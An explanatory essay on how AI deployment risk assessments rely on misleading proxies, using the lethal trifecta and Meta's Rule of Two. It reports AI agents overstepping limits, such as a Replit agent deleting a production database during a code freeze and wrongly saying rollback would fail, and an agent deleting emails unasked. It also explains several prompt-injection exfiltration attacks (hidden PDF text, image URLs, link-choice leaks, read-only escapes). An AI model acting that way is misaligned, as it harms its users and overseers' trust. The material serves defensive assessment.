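# Mistaken proxies for risk in AI deployment decisions

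## Why risk assessments use proxies and how a proxy fails

Before an organisation puts an AI system into service, someone has to judge whether its risk is acceptable. Assessors can seldom measure that risk directly, so they usually rely on proxies, which are features that are easier to check. For example, they may note that the assistant can only read files, that it has no plugins, that it is the enterprise version, or that the model is small. Most proxies carry some information about risk, but a proxy fails when an assessor assumes the feature gives more protection than it does.

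Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, had this problem in 2025. Its Agentforce platform lets businesses build AI agents for sales and marketing. One of the platform's protections was a content security policy, a list of the outside web addresses the software may contact. Researchers at Noma Security noticed that Salesforce had let a domain on this list expire, as SecurityWeek reported in *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Anyone could have registered that domain and received whatever the agents sent there.

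In the attack, which Noma called ForcedLeak, a stranger fills in a web form for sales enquiries, and the text goes into the customer database. When an employee later asks the agent to handle the enquiry, the agent follows instructions hidden in the text, collects customers' email addresses and sends them to the expired domain. Salesforce has since recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), now stops its agents from sending output to any address outside an enforced list. An assessor who had correctly noted that data could go only to addresses on the trusted list would have missed that an outsider could own one of them.

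### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over several steps as well as answering. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching mail, fetching a web page or running a command. A plugin is a tool or data connection that someone adds to an assistant beyond those it ships with, including the "connectors" that link an assistant to a company's files.

Untrusted content is text the system reads that an outsider could have written, such as the stranger's entry in the web form, an email or a web page. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content or in a link as if its user had given them. This works because a language model takes in data and commands as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Exfiltration means moving private data out to someone not entitled to it. An outbound channel is any route by which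 data can leave the system, including links, images and search queries. People tend to overlook these channels because loading a picture does not look much like sending a message.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, for practical use. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Two of the proxies that assessors cite most often, open weights and training compute, describe only the model, so they don't show which mailbox the finished system can search. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

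The last measure that needs care is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal in a given test. It means little without the number of tries behind it. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that success rates for prompt injection were falling, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of working, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, and p comes to about 6.7%. A vendor could print "7%" or "50%" for the same system and be telling the truth both times. (Real attackers learn from their failures, so the independence is a convenience, and the true relation between the two figures will differ from test to test.)

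### Why assessors use proxies

Proxies are appealing in practice because an assessor can see them before deployment, when there is no record of use to study, and can check them with almost no effort. They also let a buyer compare two products, which is hard to do with long and differently designed test reports, when such reports exist at all.

Developers often don't publicly disclose the results of safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers disclose about 30 widely used agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only five lacked a documented compliance standard, such as a security certification. A buyer comparing these products will therefore usually find a compliance standard but seldom a test result. For example, HubSpot names the outside firm that ran a penetration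 test (a simulated attack by authorised experts) on its Breeze platform but gives neither the method nor the results, so an assessor learns only that a test took place and who ran it.

Companies probably do more testing than these counts show. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and correspondence and ran no tests of their own, and only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. A large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement. But no disclosure can fill every gap in what is known about an agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that when businesses build their own agents on a platform, the platform's maker cannot foresee every setting in which a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

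Even AI developers have difficulty estimating risk directly. Aviation regulators can set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand well how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws this comparison and concludes that AI has too little history, and too many possible failures that nobody has yet seen, for estimates of the same quality. The Forum is an industry body with some interest in this conclusion, but its reasons are hard to dispute.

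*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the tradeoff assessors face between how well a measure predicts risk and how hard it is to obtain. Statistics on how people use a system after release may track the risk well but be difficult to collect, while a fact on the specification sheet is easy to find but may track the risk badly.

### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy can let an assessor down in four distinct ways, and each calls for a different check. The examples are invented.

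- The feature is absent. It is on the label or in the contract but not in the running system. A clinic approves an assistant as read-only, and the account it runs under turns out to have permission to edit records.
- The feature is irrelevant. It is really there but does not bear on the harm in question. A law firm chooses a chatbot because it encrypts stored files, when the firm's worry is that the chatbot will invent court rulings.
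- The feature is partial. It closes one path to the harm and leaves others open. A bank prevents its assistant from sending email, and the assistant can still load images from outside addresses.
- The feature is outdated. It was true at approval and has since changed. A town council approves a tool that has no web access, and an update four months later switches web search on.

Checking the live configuration will reveal an absent feature but not an irrelevant one, which comes to light only when someone names the harm they fear. To find a partial feature, the assessor has to list the other routes to that harm. An outdated feature passes all these checks on the day of approval, so the only remedy is to check again later or set up an alert for changes. In ForcedLeak, the trusted list failed in this last way, because the entry stayed the same while the registration behind it expired.

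Whether a feature is irrelevant or partly protective depends on how the assessor words the harm. Encrypting stored files is irrelevant to invented court rulings, but it is a useful but partial protection against the theft of client documents, because it stops a thief who copies the disk from reading them. An assessor who describes the harm only as "security" can't tell which case applies. A feature can also fail in more than one way. For example, a setting might block only one of five outbound channels and also reset itself after an update.

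### Filter or verdict

How much a proxy's failure matters depends on the decision it informs. Some assessors use a proxy as a filter, to decide which systems to examine more closely or which to examine first. Others use it as a verdict, treating the feature as the reason no closer examination is needed.

Suppose a company has 40 assistants waiting for approval, and eight of them have a serious flaw. Thirty of the 40 have some reassuring feature, including four of the flawed ones. So 13% of the assistants with the feature are flawed (4 in 30), compared with 40% of those without it (4 in 10). If reviewers start with the ten that lack the feature, they find half of the flawed assistants by reviewing a quarter of the total. But if they then approve the other thirty without review, they put four flawed assistants into service. The feature is a good enough proxy for deciding which assistants to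 review first, but not for approving the rest without review.

A feature can serve as a verdict only if it makes the flaw rare in absolute terms, not just rarer. As a rough test, suppose a review costs c and would catch the flaw if there is one, and an uncaught flaw brings an expected loss of L. If p is the chance that a system with the feature still has the flaw, skipping the review saves money on average only if p × L is less than c. With a review at $5,000 and a loss of $500,000, p has to be below 1%. The feature in the example lowered the chance of a flaw from 40% to 13%. That is a large drop, but 13% is still about thirteen times too high.

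Writers on AI regulation have worked out the difference between using a proxy to screen for risk and using it to decide what to allow most fully for training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) accepts compute only as an initial filter, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) states that such an imperfect proxy should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. The case for tolerating crude filters depends on the consequences of a mistake. If crossing a threshold only obliges a developer to register, a false alarm creates some unnecessary paperwork, a burden that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats as negligible beside the harms at stake. The same paper asks for careful cost-benefit analysis when a rule would prevent deployment.

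That argument covers only false alarms, not misses. If no one examines the systems a filter doesn't flag in any other way, the filter's result becomes the final judgment on them, even though no one decided that it should. Checking a random sample of those systems is a safeguard that takes little work. In the example above, a random check of five of the thirty "reassuring" assistants would have a 54% chance of finding at least one of the four flawed ones, which would show the company that its feature was not doing what it thought.

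Heavy industry has a well-documented case of a proxy being treated as a verdict. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker, examined how BP had been judging safety at its five American refineries. Rates of personal injury from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents had genuinely improved, and BP took this as a sign that process safety (the prevention of leaks, over-pressure, fires and explosions) was acceptable too. The panel found that this reliance on injury rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence". In the terms above, the injury rate was irrelevant to the harm that mattered most. The panel's charter kept it from investigating the cause of the explosion,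 so its finding concerns how BP interpreted its injury rates and does not explain the accident.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a feature failed to protect varies in strength. The strongest grade is harm to real victims, where people or organisations lost data, money or something else of value. The second is an accident without known harm, where the failure happened in ordinary use but nobody has shown that anyone was harmed. For example, a company's assistant might publish an internal file, and staff might take it down an hour later without learning whether an outsider read it. The third is a researcher demonstration, such as ForcedLeak, where researchers show a working attack that has no known use against real victims.

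Published definitions do not reliably separate events that caused harm from events that could have. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, uses "AI incident" only for events that led to harm, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for both events that caused harm and events that could have. A total of "incidents" can therefore include events that caused no harm, depending on the definition used.

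An incident can be misclassified even when the definition is sound. The security company Varonis demonstrated and disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the flaw as an incident with realised harm. The entry's stated reason is that Microsoft patched it "after being exploited", but Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists "No" under exploitation.

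Assessors have to keep the grades of evidence separate because demonstrations and real incidents support different conclusions. One good demonstration refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If a vendor says that data cannot leave a product, and researchers get data out of it, the claim is false whether or not a criminal ever tried. But ten demonstrations are no evidence that attacks are common, because their number reflects how many researchers went looking, and where. To estimate frequency, an assessor has to count accidents and victims, and adding demonstrations to that count will overstate the probability part of the risk.

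The opposite error is to dismiss a demonstration because it has no known victims. That is weak evidence when an attack would be hard to notice, and in ForcedLeak the stolen data would have gone to an address that the software already trusted. Demonstrations also become outdated. Salesforce and Microsoft have both fixed the flaws in question, so the demonstrations now prove only that a particular feature failed to block a particular attack path in a particular version. An assessor of a current product has to check whether that path is still open.

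## Tracing the path from the system to the harm

A risk assessment works better when the assessor begins with a specific harm and lists what would have to be true for it to happen. If the harm is "a stranger obtains our clients' contracts", the assessor can ask where the contracts are stored, what could make the assistant open them, and how their text could reach someone outside. An assessor who starts from the system's features can easily end up with a list of reassuring facts and no idea which harm they prevent.

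A path to the harm stays open only while all its conditions hold, so removing any one condition closes it. But any open path can lead to the harm, so the assessor has to find and close every path. Safety engineers draw this logic as a fault tree. A feature deserves full credit only if it removes a condition that every path shares.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends much the same exercise. The manager traces the path from low-trust text to a consequential effect, then looks for an independent boundary that limits the effect. A boundary is independent if it holds even when the model is mistaken or manipulated. For example, a payment system might refuse to pay any account that is not on file. The guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has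 to decide. For an agent that prepares payments, that outcome is a draft if a manager must release each payment, and a completed payment otherwise.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known list of conditions for data theft comes from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three properties:

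- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally, through any outbound channel

An attacker can steal data through an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. The attacker writes instructions somewhere the agent will read them, such as an email. The model follows the instructions, collects private data using access that its owner gave it for good reasons, and sends the data to the attacker. If the agent has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it reads no untrusted content, the attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it has no outbound channel, the data gets no further than the user's screen.

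None of this requires a bug in any tool. The three properties can come from three different tools, each harmless alone, so a company that approves tools one at a time can miss the combination. A single tool can also have all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read public messages that anyone can post, open private projects, and publish changes that outsiders can see.

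Removing a property gives much stronger protection than weakening it. Many products try to detect injected instructions, which makes attacks harder, but the research so far supports only partial risk reduction, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). As Willison reports in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adjusting their attempts as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. An assessor should count such a filter as lowering the probability of theft, but should still mark "untrusted content" as present.

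Which property to remove depends on the job. Access to private data is often the reason for having the assistant. Untrusted content is hard to keep out because it can arrive indirectly. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes support emails that automatically become tickets, which a programmer's assistant then reads. The property to remove is therefore usually the assistant's ability to send data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three to cut.

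Anthropic's web-fetching tool, for example, does this by opening only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so the model cannot compose a new address with stolen data inside it. Anthropic warns that some risk remains, and lets developers further restrict the tool to a list of approved sites. Willison points out that it is hard to choose sites that nobody could use to pass data on, and Salesforce's expired domain was on such a list.

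### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who can steer an agent might prefer to have it delete records or send fraudulent messages to the user's colleagues. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to such cases. It borrows its form from a guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which, as Willison notes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), lets code combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

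- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" means altering anything that lasts, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

Meta describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that an attacker tries to turn against its owner with a spam message. The developer can remove the bot's exposure to untrusted input (A) by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, so the attacker's text never reaches the model. The developer can remove its access to sensitive data (B) by running it where there is none, such as in a test environment. To restrict its ability to send messages (C), the developer can let it write only to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. These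 restrictions can also change within a session. An agent might browse the web with no access to internal systems, then gain that access only after it has lost the ability to communicate, in a switch that can't be reversed.

Willison liked the rule because it covered damage as well as theft, but he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He pointed out that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm even if it holds no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system as well as private data. On that reading, an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated sandbox. Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

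The reply successfully defends the rule, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "sensitive". For example, an agent might read customer comments and update a company's public web page. It has no access to private data, but a stranger could steer it into publishing a false product recall. If the web page counts as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. An assessor who thinks B covers only private data will count two properties and approve the agent.

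The other pairs also leave some harm possible. An agent with untrusted inputs and private data can give its user a false summary that an attacker planted, even if it can't send or change anything. An agent with sensitive systems and the power to change them can damage those systems by mistake, with no outsider involved. Meta lists both misinformation in an agent's response and agent mistakes among the problems the rule does not solve. It describes the rule as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

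### Inherited permissions

Access to private data is the property that assessors are most likely to underestimate, because the assistant usually has no access list of its own and uses the permissions of whoever is signed in. Microsoft promotes this as a feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can reach only the emails, chats and documents that its user may open. This limit stops a receptionist from using the assistant to read the board's papers. It offers much less protection against an outsider, who can gain the finance director's access by steering the director's assistant.

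Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a component with high privileges that makes a request on behalf of someone with lower ones. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models are "inherently confusable" in this way. David C concludes that the impact of a prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. One remedy is to lower the system's privileges, while it processes someone's text, to those of the person who wrote it. An assistant that has just opened a stranger's email would then be able to do only what the sender is allowed to do.

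Users often have permission to open far more than they need. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, a post on Microsoft's blog, blames most internal oversharing on configuration: sites open to the whole organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the site around them. These mistakes mattered less before AI assistants because an employee had to know that an exposed document existed, or stumble on it, whereas an assistant will search for it.

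Permissions can also be too broad in the actions they allow. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether a call is authorised with the specific values the model has filled in. Without such a check, an agent allowed to update payout details can send the payouts to any account. In a test with a mock shop, LangChain's default settings let a compromised model redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. A separate check against a list of verified accounts, which the model could not alter, blocked the same call. Developers can add such a check themselves, and the study attacked no live service.

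### Harms that need no attacker

An agent can also go wrong while everyone involved means well. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Even if the supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

In early 2026, a Meta employee asked an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source platform, to sort through her inbox, and the agent deleted emails without permission, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

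The larger incident in that report came from wrong advice. An engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an inaccurate answer there without approval. An employee followed it, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they had no right to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that no user data was mishandled, so by the grades of evidence used earlier, this is an accident without known harm.

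In *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, Mann attributed the exposure to an agent that acted without approval, while Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question. The accounts are compatible, since the agent posted without approval but a person made the change that exposed the data. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two would have covered this path, because it involved no hostile text and no data left the company. The path can instead be described by listing its conditions: the answer was wrong, someone relied on it, and nobody checked the change before it took effect. A company can't guarantee that every answer is accurate, but it can require a second person to approve changes to access rights.

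Some harm comes from conversation alone. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that a model that only produces text can still cause unsafe content or misinformation, and they list dangerous recommendations among the things a safe system must prevent. For example, a person with chest pain might ask a chatbot whether to wait until morning and be told that the pain is probably indigestion. A bad answer can cause harm if the person trusts it, even when the system has no tools, private data or outbound channel. An assessor therefore has to ask who will use the system and what they might rely on it for.

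### A worked example: mail and documents at a 200-person firm

An invented architecture firm with 200 employees wants an assistant that searches each employee's mail, calendar and shared documents, looks things up on the web, and answers questions. The supplier's proposed settings also let it send replies, move meetings, file or delete messages and edit documents without asking first. The firm has added no plugins. The table lists what the assessor finds, with a change that would remove or limit each item.

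| Part of the path | What the assessor finds | What would remove or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | All mail, calendar entries and documents that the signed-in employee can open, including client contracts, competition bids and a payroll folder that someone once shared with all staff | Correct the sharing on the payroll folder; exclude the most sensitive folders from the assistant's searches |
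| People who can put text in front of it | Anyone who sends an email or a calendar invitation; clients and contractors who add files to shared project folders; owners of web pages that a search returns | Exclude outside mail and files, at the cost of much of the assistant's usefulness |
| Outbound channel: links | An answer can contain a link with data in its address, which leaves when the employee clicks | Allow links only to approved addresses |
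| Outbound channel: images | The employee's screen can load a picture from an outside address, and the request can carry data without a click | Block images from outside addresses |
| Outbound channel: search queries | Words from mail and documents can enter a query, which goes to the search provider; if the search tool also opens web addresses, data can reach whoever runs the site | Turn off web search, or run it in a separate session that has no access to the firm's data |
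| Outbound channel: replies | The assistant can email anyone, and can include text from any file the employee can open | Limit recipients to colleagues, or have the employee approve each message and its recipient |
| What it can change | Messages sent in the employee's name, meetings, filed or deleted mail, and every document the employee can edit | Withdraw the power to delete and edit; keep earlier versions so that staff can undo changes |
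| People who rely on its answers | Staff who look up fees, deadlines and building rules; clients who receive its replies | Check important figures against the original document before anyone acts on them |

The link and image rows describe leaks that researchers have demonstrated in real products. Search queries are included because they can carry internal information even in normal use. Microsoft gives the example of an employee who asks Copilot to compare an internal strategy document with another company's public plans. Copilot picks out the document's main theme, clean energy policy, and puts it in a web query. It doesn't send the document itself, and Microsoft removes the user's and the organisation's identifiers from the query. For most customers, web search is available unless an administrator turns it off. Sending a few words to a search provider is far less serious than leaking a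 contract to a thief, but it might still concern a firm that is secretly preparing a bid.

The firm's assistant has all three properties of the trifecta and all three in Meta's rule. An outsider's text can reach it in four ways (email, invitations, shared folders and web pages), and a stolen contract can leave in four ways, which makes 16 possible routes for the same theft. Blocking images, links and web search removes three ways out and one way in, leaving three routes that all end in a reply. Restricting replies to colleagues closes those as well, provided that no colleague's mailbox forwards messages outside.

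The payroll folder deserves attention first. Suppose an outsider sends the same planted email to all 200 employees, and each has an independent 1% chance of asking the assistant something that makes it read the message. The probability that at least one assistant reads it is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and any of those assistants can reach the payroll folder because all staff can open it. If only the three people in finance could open the folder, the probability that an assistant with access to it reads the message would be 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. A theft is less likely than these figures, because the model would also have to follow the instructions and have an open way to send the data out. Even so, the firm could greatly reduce this risk by correcting one sharing setting, without changing the AI.

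Even with every outbound channel closed, the last two rows of the table still apply. An architect might ask the system for the fee agreed with a client, get the figure from an outdated draft, and quote it in a meeting. To prevent that, the firm has to decide which answers its staff must check against the signed contract.

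## Read-only tools: what they prevent and what they leave open

A read-only tool lets an AI system look at information without changing it. For example, an agent with read-only access to a shop's database can look up an order but can't cancel it. Deleting or altering a record requires write permission, so read-only access, if enforced, prevents that kind of damage through the tool. It doesn't prevent theft, because a thief only needs the system to read the data and pass it on.

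### The damage that read-only access prevents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its customers. The agent deleted the live production database, which held real records, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, Fortune (2025) reported, but he recovered the data manually. By the grades of evidence used earlier, this is harm to a real victim, though the loss was temporary.

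The code freeze failed because it was only an instruction to the model, and the agent could still delete data. If the agent had been using a read-only account, the database would have blocked any attempt to do so.

An agent that builds software has to write somewhere, so Replit could not make its agent read-only everywhere. Instead, the company began automatically separating each customer's development database from the production one. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this would prevent the error "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. Replit also announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode, in which customers can discuss changes with the agent without risking their live code.

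Other vendors offer read-only access as a setting. Supabase, which hosts databases for application developers, publishes a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. The server is a program that offers tools to the model. Supabase advises customers to use it only with development data, but adds, "If you must connect to real data, set the server to read-only mode". In that mode, every query runs as a database user without write permission.

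Read-only mode can also prevent some data theft. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a Supabase database using text submitted by an outsider. When a developer's AI assistant read the text, it followed the instructions inside, collected private data and wrote it into a field the outsider could see. As Willison (2025) pointed out, read-only mode would have closed that channel by blocking the write.

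Supabase is more cautious about its own read-only setting. Its *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports no known leak from any customer through MCP, but still ranks prompt injection as the top concern, even in read-only mode. The two views are compatible because read-only mode only stops the assistant from using the database to send data out. A coding assistant often has other tools, and any that can reach the internet may offer another way to send the data.

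Some vendors promise more safety than read-only tools provide. In a guide to its own MCP server, GitHub recommends read-only mode for code reviews "where you want context without risk". The mode prevents an agent from pushing unwanted changes, but the agent can still read private code, and the guide doesn't discuss where that code might go.

### How reading sends data out

To fetch a web page, software sends the page's address to the computer that hosts the site, and whoever runs that computer can record the request. If an agent puts a client's name into the address, the site's owner receives the name, even if no such page exists. The tool can reasonably be called read-only, since the request changes nothing in the client's file, but it can also send information out. Anthropic's developer page *Web fetch tool* warns that website publishers may retain whatever an address contains, even when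 a developer uses the tool under an agreement that Anthropic will retain nothing.

Researchers have used such requests to take private data out of Notion, Superhuman and Claude. All three cases are researcher demonstrations.

#### Notion's web search

Notion makes software that companies use for notes, documents and databases. In September 2025 it released version 3.0, whose agents could search both the web and the customer's workspace. By the next day, Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity had published an attack, which Willison summarised in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*.

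The attack started with a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but had instructions hidden in white text on a white background. A user uploaded it and asked for a summary. The agent followed the hidden instructions by reading the company's client list and putting the clients' names and revenue into a web address. Its search tool then requested that address, which sent the data to a server standing in for the attacker's.

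Notion responded with several changes, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). It improved its detection of hidden instructions and now requires a user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious link or one the model composed. Administrators can also turn off web access. Better detection lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and the approval step helps if the user looks closely at the address. Only turning off web access removes this channel completely, but then the agent can't look anything up online.

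#### Superhuman's mail summaries

In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor published *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which describes a similar attack on Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. An outsider sends an email containing instructions, and the attack works even if the recipient never opens it. When the recipient asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant reads the planted email with the rest. Following the instructions, it copies the contents of other emails into the web address of a picture and places the picture in its answer. The recipient's browser tries to load the picture, and the request delivers the emails to the attacker. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails in one answer and parts of more than 40 in another.

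In this attack, the assistant was summarising mail and used no tool that could send or change anything. The browser made the request while displaying the answer, so limiting the assistant's tools would not have stopped the attack.

Superhuman had a content security policy at that point, like the one Salesforce used. It blocked requests to unknown sites but allowed Google Docs, whose domain also hosts forms that anyone can create. PromptArmor sent the emails to a form it had created. Unlike the expired domain on Salesforce's list, this one still belonged to its trusted owner, but Google let strangers receive data there.

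PromptArmor also found a second way to get data out: the assistant's web search could open any web address, without a picture or a form. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on 8 December 2025, the first working day after the report, and deployed further fixes until 11 January. The same weakness existed in OpenAI's Codex, from which PromptArmor later extracted emails using the same combination of a picture and a Google form.

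Grammarly, which belongs to the same company as Superhuman, had a similar flaw in how its AI displayed pictures. PromptArmor considered the danger lower there because the AI appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions. The model was therefore unlikely to process private data and an outsider's text together, which the lethal trifecta requires.

#### Claude's web fetching

Anthropic had anticipated leaks through web addresses, and its web-fetching tool refuses to open an address that Claude has made up. But in *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) still got personal data out of the ordinary Claude chat app, using what Paul calls a tool "designed to be read-only". The app keeps a summary of the user's past conversations and can search the conversations, so it held private data even though Paul had connected no files or mailbox.

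Claude could open an address if the user had typed it, if a web search had returned it, or if it was a link on a page that Claude had already fetched. Paul used the links. His test site posed as a coffee shop and presented Claude with a fake security check, in which it had to identify its user by choosing among links. Claude never composed an address of its own, but the site's owner could see which links it opened and reconstruct the answer from them. Paul, who was also the user in this test, extracted his own name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the fake check only to Claude, so a person inspecting it in a browser would have had trouble spotting the attack.

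Each choice among n links can leak up to log₂ n bits, so one choice among 32 links leaks at most five bits, which is enough to specify a letter. Ten such choices are enough for a ten-letter name. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of pages the tool may fetch, though there is no cap by default. With a cap of five, and one fetch used to open the site, four choices remain, enough for about four letters. A cap therefore limits how much an attacker can learn from such a page but does not stop the leak.

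Anthropic went further and stopped the tool from following links that it finds inside fetched pages, according to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally, and it paid no bounty. The change closes the route even if another site's story fools Claude, though it also limits Claude's ability to browse somewhat. Companies that build their own products on the tool should check whether their version still follows these links. In June 2026, before Paul's report, Anthropic's developer documentation also allowed addresses from earlier fetch results, and it advised against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

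### Limits that the software failed to enforce

In these three cases the tools changed nothing, and the data leaked anyway. In other products, the read-only limit itself did not work.

Anthropic published a reference server that connected AI models to the Postgres database program through MCP. The server was meant to let an agent query a database without changing it, so it ran each query in a read-only session, during which the database would refuse any change. Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how a crafted query could end that session early and then do anything the server's database account allowed, including deleting every table. Researchers demonstrated the attack, and Datadog describes no real victims.

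The fix reached users slowly. A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, applied the patch the day it received it. On 29 May Anthropic corrected its source code and retired the server, but the package that people download stayed unpatched. In August the package still had about 21,000 downloads a week, though that figure overstates the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. An assessor who looked only at the corrected source code would have concluded that the limit worked, while the installed copy still had the flaw.

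Datadog recommends giving the server a database account with restricted privileges in any case. A query that escaped the read-only session would then still lack permission to delete anything. An attacker could still have changed the settings of a shared database connection so that other users' queries failed, but failed queries are much easier to recover from than deleted tables.

Other products have had the same kind of failure. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists another MCP database server from 2025 that did not properly enforce its read-only mode. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disclosed a similar flaw in its own Postgres server. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), an attacker could get past the read-only check by planting text that the server would later process. On databases that customers hosted themselves, the attacker could then run commands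 on the underlying machine, which is worse than changing a few records. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.1.7.

Datadog points out that a conventional application would never let a user's input run as an arbitrary database command, whereas these servers are meant to run whatever query the model writes. The server's developer therefore has to foresee every form a harmful query could take. With a restricted account, nobody has to foresee them, because the database checks permission whenever a query would make a change.

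Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had a related problem with commands instead of queries. It asks for confirmation before running a command on the programmer's computer, unless the command is on a list that Anthropic considered safe. That list was too broad, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. An attacker who could get untrusted content into the agent's input could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without asking for confirmation. The entry doesn't mention any victims.

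OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) rates the severity of this flaw at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability. An attacker could therefore steal files without altering or disabling anything. Someone who listed commands as safe just because they don't change files would miss this danger. Anthropic fixed the list in version 1.0.4 and later forced users of older versions to update.

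### Labels supplied by the tool's developer

MCP has a standard annotation, readOnlyHint, for marking a tool as read-only. The server supplies the annotation along with the tool, so it records what the server's developer believes, or wants others to believe, about the tool. The annotation doesn't remove any permissions, so a tool that can delete files can still delete them when marked read-only.

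A wrong label can do harm when other software relies on it. GitHub notes that VS Code, a popular code editor, skips its permission prompts for the tools in GitHub's read-only set because they make no changes. This saves the programmer from approving dozens of harmless lookups. But if an editor accepted a false read-only label from an unknown developer, it would skip the prompt at which a person might have noticed the problem.

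How much trust the label deserves therefore depends on who wrote it and what enforces it. GitHub runs both its server and the service the server connects to, and its read-only mode does more than label tools. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) quotes GitHub's configuration guide, which calls the mode a "strict security filter" that disables write tools even when someone has explicitly enabled them.

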